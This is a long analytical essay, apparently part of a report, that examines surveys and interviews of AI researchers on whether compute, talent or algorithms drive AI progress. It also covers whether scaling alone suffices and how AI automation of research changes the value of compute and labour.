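In the preprint, Grace and colleagues argued that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the common view that cheaper computing is "the dominant driver" of AI progress. This reading is fair, though limited. Someone who thought only cheap chips mattered should have given high figures for hardware and near zero for the rest, and the median respondent did not.

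But cheaper computing is only part of the growth in compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* gives a doubling time of five months for the compute used in notable AI models. At that rate, compute would double 24 times in ten years, and a twentyfold fall in price would account for only a little more than four of those doublings. Most of the rest would have to come from companies spending more on compute. In the AI Impacts survey, this spending falls under funding, along with salaries and everything else labs pay for. A respondent who believed compute explained nearly all progress could therefore have given moderate answers to both questions.

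The likely misunderstandings weaken the argument further, because reversed answers would make the spread look more even than it really is. The survey gives some reason to doubt that falling chip prices alone drove AI progress. It provides much less evidence about compute as a whole, which measurements of past progress test better.

Grace and colleagues claimed less in the journal version. They moved the question from the main text to an appendix and cut both the argument about the dominant driver and the statement that researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest effects. They kept the findings that slower falls in computing costs would have reduced progress the most and that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, along with the warning about answers of 0% and 100%. The anonymised data are public, so other researchers could calculate the 2023 medians and check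 whether the order of the inputs changes without the extreme answers.

The answers are also more relevant to policies that restrict an input, such as chip export controls, than to policies that supply more of it, because all five questions are about having less of an input. If compute and researchers are complements, a researcher could consistently believe that more expensive chips would have reduced past progress by 60% and that a new public computing centre would achieve almost nothing. Even for export controls, the answers are an imperfect guide, because respondents imagined higher computing costs for everyone, while controls are meant to raise them only for certain countries.

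## Polls on whether more compute and data will be enough

Judging how much slower past progress would have been with less compute is different from predicting how far more compute will take the field. Since 2012, pollsters have asked AI researchers what will lead to human-level AI, how much unlimited compute would help, and whether scaling (training models with more compute and data while keeping the basic method) will be enough by itself. In the two polls with a direct question about scaling, large majorities doubted that it would be enough. Even someone who thinks compute matters more than anything else could have given that answer.

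### Two polls from before the language-model boom

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people and receiving 170 responses. Seventy-two respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, and 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 from a Greek association of AI researchers.

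Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience, with 42% each. 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster computing hardware and 35.5% large-scale datasets.

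Today's leading models are neural networks trained on very large datasets with fast chips. All three ingredients were on the list, and each was ticked by fewer than 40% of respondents. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin only weeks before the first invitations went out, so respondents had little time to see what the combination could do.

The order of the options doesn't mean much, because the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes (the percentages add up to about 474%) and random error on each figure is about 7 points either way. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before predicting a date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". Still, 32.5% ticked methods that were "currently completely unknown", which is relevant to later arguments about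 scaling. Anyone who also ticked faster hardware would have expected compute to contribute a lot without being enough.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked a more direct question about compute, which was how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. They approached random attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. Of the respondents, 51.2% expected the rate of progress to at least double.

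This is weaker support for compute than it may appear, because a doubling is a small gain from unlimited compute. In the formula Whitfill and Wu used, unlimited compute produces unlimited research effort if σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, is 1 or higher. If σ is 0.5, and the two inputs have equal weights and equal starting amounts, unlimited compute exactly doubles research effort, after which only more researchers would help. The nearly half of respondents who expected less than a doubling therefore seem to have thought that something other than compute would soon hold progress back. The comparison is rough because the formula describes research effort, while respondents were estimating progress.

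The wording also combines having more compute with sharing it more widely. An academic with four GPUs might expect a large gain from giving everyone the compute big companies already had, even if those companies gained little.

On the same page of the questionnaire, respondents saw a graph of OpenAI's 2018 estimate that compute for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. This may have encouraged high answers about unlimited compute. The median forecast was a better than 75% chance that the trend would last another ten years, which would have multiplied that compute by about 20 billion. The trend did not last, which suggests that many respondents extended the line without working out what it would cost.

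### What language researchers believed in 2022, and what they thought others believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. The analysis covers 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these respondents, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the US.

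One statement was that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the compute and data that could exist this century. Only 17% of respondents agreed, including those who agreed weakly. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many would agree, and the average guess was 47%. This was the largest gap between average guess and actual agreement in the survey.

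Even a respondent who thought scaling would solve 95% of important problems should have disagreed with the statement, so the 17% agreement rate doesn't show how many of those problems the other 83% expected scaling to solve.

The answer format may also explain part of the gap. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and people who are unsure often choose the middle one. This makes rare opinions look overestimated and common ones underestimated, a pattern that also appeared with other statements.

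| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

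But guessing towards the middle can't explain all of the errors. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Respondents' guesses for both figures were at least 12 points too low, even though the true figures were in the middle. So NLP researchers did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scaling, and an official who asks a few of them what the field thinks could get the same mistaken impression.

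Some of the 72% who saw too much focus on scale may believe that scaling works very well but want the field to spend more of its time on other things, because companies are already doing plenty of it. Respondents who saw too much focus on scale were also more likely to say that private companies had too much influence on the field (a correlation of 0.43, the strongest between questions from different parts of the survey). Michael and colleagues suggest that concern about industry may partly reflect unease about expensive research led by private firms.

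Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most common answer, chosen by 33%, was "problem formulation and task design", though respondents had expected it to be hardware and data scaling. CSET's respondents ranked algorithms first among the drivers of progress over the next decade, but their survey didn't offer problem formulation as an option, so the two surveys may disagree less than they seem to.

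### The 2025 AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About 20% were students.

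News stories usually present the AAAI result as 76% of 475 researchers, but fewer people may have answered the question. Respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the result rests on roughly 150 to 260 people. Random error would still be at most about 7 points, too little to cast doubt on the majority among those who answered. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic. AAAI gives a similar warning about its embodied AI results.

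Answers to the questions on reasoning give some idea of what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Reasoning was relevant to the research of 79% of those who answered, so some of them were predicting demand for their own speciality.

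Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was AAAI's president during the study, doubts that more compute and data will be enough. In an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, she pointed out that some models could solve maths olympiad problems at gold-medal level and still fail at simple arithmetic. She suggested combining neural networks with structured reasoning, for example by having a symbolic program check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. IBM has a research project on such combinations.

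### Why doubters may still put compute first

The AAAI question covers only whether scaling is enough to reach one very ambitious goal, not whether compute is the most important input or whether a government should buy more of it.

Researchers can doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough and still have good reason to want more compute. A researcher who said in 2016 that scaling up the language models of the day would never produce anything like GPT-3 would probably have been right, because GPT-3 depended on the Transformer, which came out in 2017. She would also have been right to want more chips, because the Transformer made additional compute far more useful. New methods can raise the value of compute, and researchers need compute to discover which new methods work.

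In the NLP Metasurvey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, while only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques would solve practically any NLP problem. So at least about 40% must have thought that large models had brought AGI closer but that scaling alone would not solve everything in their own field.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for building systems of AI agents instead of one ever-larger model, makes a similar argument. It accepts that scaling is effective but says that each further increase brings smaller gains. If that's true, it is a reason to spend more on other things, but how much more depends on what they would add for the same money. None of these polls measured that, so a ministry can't use the 76% to decide whether to spend its next $10 million on chips or doctorates.

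### What is a "current approach"?

The AAAI result also depends on what respondents took "current AI approaches" to mean. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that 76% doubted that "adding more computing power and data to current AI models" would lead to AGI. TechSpot's wording is narrower than the survey's, since one approach can produce many different models.

When Michael and colleagues ran their survey in 2022, scaling a language model mostly meant pretraining, in which a larger network learns to predict the next word in a larger collection of text. Companies have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Companies also let models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute for each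 question. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, while AAAI's panel was at work.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of recent progress, all of which companies can scale: pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute a model uses while answering, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Two people with the same expectations could therefore disagree about whether scaling will succeed. One who counts all four drivers as scaling could think success likely, while one who counts only pretraining could think it very unlikely. AAAI's report lists "large reasoning models" alongside combinations of neural networks and symbolic methods as research into unsolved problems, so respondents may well have disagreed about whether such models were already a current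 approach.

Tool use makes scaling even harder to distinguish from other approaches. A language model that writes a mathematical proof and has a conventional program check it is close to the combination Rossi proposed. A company can also improve such a system by training a larger model and letting it make more attempts. If such systems reached AGI, both doubters and believers in scaling could say they had expected it.

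### Progress since the AAAI survey

AI has advanced quickly since AAAI published its results in March 2025. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had underestimated its pace, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He judged that all four drivers have continued to work.

Experts in a 2025 survey disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of this happening by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

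The fast progress that Todd found is a serious problem for anyone who took the 76% as a prediction that AI would soon stall. It doesn't refute the respondents, who were asked about AGI, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. Michael and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined in their survey. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check proofs, so success there may not carry over to work where good answers are harder to recognise. Fast progress also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute rather than better methods.

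Some experts still expect scaling to run into limits. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the conclusions of a 12-person panel, published in November 2026 by Stanford's long-running study of AI. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. Its view is not entirely independent of AAAI's, because the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on AAAI's panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

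The Stanford panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The first two could reduce the need for compute, but a model that reasons for longer uses more compute on every question, so companies that follow the panel's forecast could still end up buying more chips.

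## Interviews with researchers at leading AI companies

Few respondents in any of the surveys work at leading AI companies. Three interview studies together covered 38 people, about half of them current or former staff of those companies. Percentages from groups this small mean little, but interviews show the reasons behind people's answers.

All three studies were about AI systems taking over AI research, which is close to the question of what would limit progress if skilled labour were no longer scarce.

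### Whom the interviewers reached

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) describes one-hour interviews he held for Epoch AI with eight researchers and engineers. He looked for people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, his own contacts and referrals. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen asked what their daily work involved, which parts of it AI might automate within five years, and what they thought of two sample tests for AI agents.

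In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, all from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the results. Participants imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original, giving it 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the company received free compute to run the copies. The interviewers asked how much faster a past project would have gone, then how much faster the whole field would move.

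This scenario makes compute the obvious bottleneck because it assumes nearly unlimited labour but limited compute. The interviewers also used the phrase "compute bottleneck" in a later question. Participants' choice of bottleneck is therefore less informative than the size of the speed-up they expected.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the largest study. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They sought out people who disagreed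 with each other, but were unlikely to invite anyone who had never thought about AI automating research.

### What the researchers named as limits

In 16 of the 25 transcripts from the 2026 study, participants mention something that could hold back automated research. Compute came up in 11 and data in 5. The planned questions named neither, so their wording didn't push people towards one or the other. But a participant who never mentioned data may still have thought it important. Field also coded these themes without a second reader to check them.

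The 11 mentions of compute also reflect different opinions. Some participants saw a shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Neither opinion implies that compute limits research today. One frontier-lab scientist said the key current constraint is human time, which would "drop out" once models could evaluate their own answers. Another saw no limit except perhaps data, which would determine how far self-improvement could go.

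Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the difficulty was validation, because a model can easily produce a thousand ideas but someone has to pick the few worth testing. Owen heard much the same in 2024. Six of his eight participants said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, though these took little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation.

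"Talent" covers at least two inputs, people who can write and debug an experiment and people who can tell which experiment to run. A lab may have plenty of the first and very few of the second. CSET's finding that 52% of respondents would have spent extra money on hiring first covers both kinds of hire.

Labs also have competing uses for compute. Three of Owen's participants pointed out that AI agents need compute to run, and that a lab might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Ten of Field and colleagues' interviews touched on the trade-off between using compute for a lab's own research and using it to serve customers. One participant expected companies to find research the more valuable use, because $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

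In Forethought's scenario the agents cost nothing to run, so the shortage is of compute for experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works usually has to train a model with it and wait. One participant said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not make an enormous difference. The participants' estimates varied widely:

| Participant | Normal progress, and how long it would take with 900 times the labour | Speed-up | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale |
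|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times | More than fixing every bug (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarises these answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster. One person gave the 20, and nobody else went above 10. The lowest estimate, for the next three years of progress, is below 2. All five stressed their uncertainty, but even the most optimistic expected the speed-up to be far smaller than the increase in labour.

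The last column of the table may explain much of the disagreement. If small experiments reliably predict results in large models, clever researchers can learn a lot with few chips. One participant warned that small experiments often don't predict those results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested the method only on small models might have dropped it.

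Some work needs few chips. One participant said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. Another said that robotics lacks real-world data, which accumulates slowly regardless of how many researchers need it.

### Why ten times the labour may not double the output

Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort makes the reasoning precise. In simpler notation it is:

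Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, written as σ in the earlier version, is 1/(1−r).

A hypothetical lab has a = 0.5 and starts with K, L and Y all equal to 1. It then gets ten times the labour but no more compute. If the elasticity is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes √(KL), so output rises to √10, or about 3.2.

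If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Output is then 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks the 0.05 towards zero but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so output can never exceed 2. Similarly, someone who spends half of each project thinking and half waiting for a computer could at most halve the total time by thinking faster.

| Elasticity | Output with a tenth of the labour | With 10 times | With 900 times |
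|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 4.6 | About 300 |

Every estimate that Forethought collected is below the 30 in the table, so if compute and labour are weighted equally, all five participants were treating them as complements. This is only a rough reading, because an elasticity of 1 with more weight on compute would give similar figures. Participants may also have expected good ideas to become harder to find, which the formula leaves out.

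The table also shows that a large slowdown from losing researchers does not imply a large speedup from adding them. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenth of the labour makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster. This weakens an argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that a much larger AI workforce could speed up progress substantially, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as many or a tenth as fast. They are probably right about the slowdown, but it is weak evidence for the speedup.

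### What is the elasticity?

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero, come from the same 27 observations. They differ because they measure compute differently. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of a computing operation fell steeply while wages at AI companies rose, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. If compute is measured in operations, the companies appear to have replaced an expensive input with a cheap one. But models grew so much faster than operations became cheaper that the price of one experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

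Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis for different years, for DeepMind alone, and with other ways of calculating wages and prices. The estimate based on experiments stayed close to zero or below it. The estimate based on operations was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. A value below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is not clearly different from 1.

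The stability of the near-zero estimate offers limited reassurance, because this version of the analysis holds training compute constant and assumes research compute is always a third of it. Only the number of staff can vary. An elasticity near zero therefore means little more than that companies did not cut staff as wages rose relative to chip prices. They might have kept hiring simply because they were competing with each other.

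The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, though this estimate and the one-third figure may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity if the ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

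Forethought's participants disagreed about how much a lab can learn from small experiments, a question that also underlies these problems with the data. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, a lab can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model treats how far small runs can be extrapolated as a constant. But if AI systems get better at such predictions, labour will in effect be replacing compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models but may learn little from small tests about what works at ever larger scales.

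Cunningham and colleagues also consider the existing estimates inconclusive. They write that labs would ideally give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

This would be a better survey question than any that CSET or AI Impacts asked, because it varies one input at a time and by the same amount. But doubling an input is too small a change to reveal much about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those gains apart. With ten times the labour, the gains are about 80% and 360%, so asking about a tenfold increase would distinguish the two elasticities much better, even if managers found it harder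 to imagine.

### When AI systems do the research labour

A large increase in labour is now more than a thought experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

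In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, one of Owen's participants had described a gain of 20% to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit for the next five years. The forecast that engineering would be automated first has proved more accurate than the cautious forecasts of how quickly automation would happen.

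Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Anthropic says its staff are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

For implementation, a lab can now use compute in place of talent by running more agents instead of hiring engineers, but this leaves fewer chips for experiments or customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is not public, so it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, but the trade-off that Owen's participants described is now clearly real.

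Automation should also make compute more valuable, whichever of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate. When people do all the research, doubling compute doubles only K, and with an elasticity of 0.5 output rises by a third. If AI systems did all the research on the lab's own chips, doubling compute would double both K and L, which in this formula doubles output at any elasticity. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some of the extra agents would duplicate each other's work.

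The value of talent is harder to predict. If nothing can replace good human judgement, the few people who have it become the scarce input, and each is worth more as the work they direct gets cheaper. Demand for people who mainly carry out others' ideas would probably fall. A country that trained thousands more machine learning engineers might then have invested in the skills that compute replaces most easily.

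But AI may soon take over judgement from humans. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its Claude models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so these figures overstate the models' ability, and the improvement over five months is more meaningful than either figure.

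*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for research judgement, gives a cleaner comparison. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. This agent is the same for every model. Human experts attempt the same tasks with the same compute and time. The score is a multiplier on compute. A model with a score of 2 matches the expert baseline in half the time on the same hardware. Since December 2025, this multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before.

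Better judgement raises the ceiling on output, which more labour alone cannot do. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, output was 1.8, and adding more labour could never raise it above 2. If better-chosen experiments make each GPU-hour twice as informative, output rises to 3.3 and the ceiling to 4. Forethought's more optimistic participants expected AI researchers to get around a shortage of chips this way.

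It is much less certain that this works at the scale of the largest models. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Forethought's participants had described this difficulty with small experiments two years earlier.

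Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI labour could already keep speeding up AI progress without more chips or people. For that to happen, they estimate, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points its models had risen since early 2025, comes to about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon. By their rough estimate, though, labs still needed a growing supply of compute in 2026 to keep accelerating.

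Agents also change the meaning of survey answers from researchers outside the labs. In 2022, a professor who needed programming help would have told CSET she wanted to hire someone. Today she might ask for compute to run coding agents to meet the same need. Anyone who repeats CSET's budget question will have to ask respondents what the compute is for.

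## Differences by employer, compute use and seniority

In interviews, lab staff often named compute as a limit on AI research, while the mostly academic respondents to CSET's survey preferred hiring people to getting more compute. This may be because the two groups work under different conditions. Gelles and colleagues compared the academics in CSET's survey with the company researchers and found surprisingly little difference. People who already used a lot of compute differed more clearly from everyone else, whichever sector they worked in.

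### Academics and companies in the CSET survey

CSET asked respondents how much compute they had used for their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Academics had spent significantly less money on compute than company researchers (p < .001), but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU-hours (p = .200).

The cost figures probably exaggerate the gap between academics and company researchers. Among academics, 82% used their institution's own computers and 46% used nothing else, while the shares among company researchers were 52% and 22%. A professor whose university bought a cluster years ago may answer "$0" for a project that ran on it for months. Cloud companies also give academics discounts. Gelles and colleagues therefore trust GPU-hours more, and more respondents could give a figure for GPU-hours (332) than for cost (261).

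But the GPU-hour figures probably understate the gap. 18% of company researchers gave neither figure, against 9% of academics. If some of them withheld figures for very large projects because of confidentiality, the company figures are too low. The highest answer option was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", which a company with 10,000 GPUs uses in about two days. A project just over that threshold would be recorded the same way as one a hundred times larger.

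The sectors could still differ in GPU-hours despite the p-value of .200. If the standard deviation between projects is a factor of ten, which is only a guess, the result is compatible with one sector using about 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as the other.

Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years (p = .004). But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would stop them contributing to AI over the next decade.

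These answers are compatible if academics who fall behind move to topics that need less compute and so have little reason to worry. Researchers also change employers, and heavy compute users were more likely to call compute an important factor in leaving academia. Someone who left a university for a company in 2020 to get more GPUs would be a company researcher in CSET's 2022 figures. The academics most bothered by limited compute may already have left, which would make the two sectors look more alike.

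### What a GPU-hour leaves out

Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use cheaper, slower GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* can be used to estimate how much this matters, because it gives training times for the same models on different chips. The RTX 3090, a desktop card, cost about $1,300 in 2024. The A100 and H100, both data-centre chips, cost about $19,000 and $30,000. The table gives the days needed to train four Pythia language models with four GPUs of each type.

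| Model size (parameters) | RTX 3090 | A100 | H100 | RTX 3090 time ÷ A100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 | 6.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 | 10.4 |

Training the one-billion-parameter model takes about 7,400 GPU-hours on the desktop cards, 1,700 on A100s and 770 on H100s. The A100 is the fairer comparison for CSET's respondents, who answered before H100s were on sale. An academic with desktop cards could still report four times as many GPU-hours as a company researcher who had done the same work on A100s.

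The difference grows with the size of the model because the RTX 3090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the versions of the other two chips in this test. When a model doesn't fit, the computer has to split it between cards or keep moving parts of it in and out of slower memory. GPU-hours are therefore most misleading for large models, the kind of research that people usually have in mind when they worry about academic compute. (The longest times are extrapolations. Nobody ran four cards for 1,769 days.)

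GPU-hours also don't measure how long researchers wait for results. Four GPUs running all year use about 35,000 GPU-hours, as do 400 GPUs running for less than four days. Two researchers could therefore give CSET the same answer even if one learned within a week that her idea had failed and the other took a year to find out.

Training time also depends on skill. With default software settings, four A100s would need 41 days to train the one-billion-parameter model. The 18 days in the table come from testing many combinations of settings and keeping the fastest. A group without someone who can do this gets less than half as much training from the same chips, and its members might reasonably say that they lack either compute or talent.

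### How much hardware researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* surveyed 50 people at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical academic in the survey had about four GPUs. Among all respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, in large part because of its price. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

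Several respondents also complained of long waits for GPUs, which one said could last up to two or three days, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Only 17% had pre-trained even a model with fewer than a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 5,900 foundation model papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and a survey of 229 first authors about 312 papers. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to their own purposes. The median accepted paper also used four GPUs, although one might expect this research to need many more. The mean was 46 because a few papers used a very large number.

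Only about 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs used, and the published numbers are often too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the paper with its author's own account for 140 papers. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some authors explained that they had not counted experiments left out of the final version.

Hao and colleagues also compared papers by the total speed of their GPUs, which accounts for chip quality, and still found no significant difference between academic and company papers. This is evidence against the idea that better chips give the typical company author a big hidden advantage. It isn't conclusive, because total speed doesn't measure how long the GPUs ran, and the survey had only 36 entries from company authors, compared with 267 from academics.

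GPU use depended more on the kind of work than on the employer. Papers about pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running models, but they made up only 13% of the total. Most authors started from a model someone else had trained, most often one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Four GPUs are enough for a lot of research on a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

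Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 NLP researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), and 229 of them stated how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of the 229 (6.6%) had access to more than 100 GPUs each, and together they accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. They averaged roughly 640 each, compared with seven or eight for the other 214.

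Researchers at large companies had the most GPUs as a group, but Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between any two types of employer after correcting for the number of comparisons. Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs but had the least trouble running their experiments. Like CSET's academics, they may have chosen work that suited their hardware.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in published papers. Around 30% of teams with industry authors had better hardware than the best academic teams, while some others had about the same hardware as academic teams. The largest academic-led model of its kind, a protein model trained on a US national laboratory's supercomputers, used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

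So academics can be short of compute even though CSET finds little difference between the sectors. The typical company researcher also has modest hardware, and an academic with four GPUs can accumulate a substantial number of GPU-hours by running them for a long time. Comparing typical researchers therefore reveals little about the few who can train the largest models. Their opinions would also be hard to detect. If 12 of CSET's 120 company respondents worked at frontier labs and all of them disagreed with their colleagues, the industry result would move by at most 10 percentage points. With samples of this size, random error in the difference between the sectors can be about as large.

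The modest hardware left many researchers short of compute. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 57% said they had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year because they lacked compute. That figure may be too high for the field as a whole, because the survey was about compute and its environmental impact and was advertised partly on Twitter, so it probably attracted people who were unhappy about the subject.

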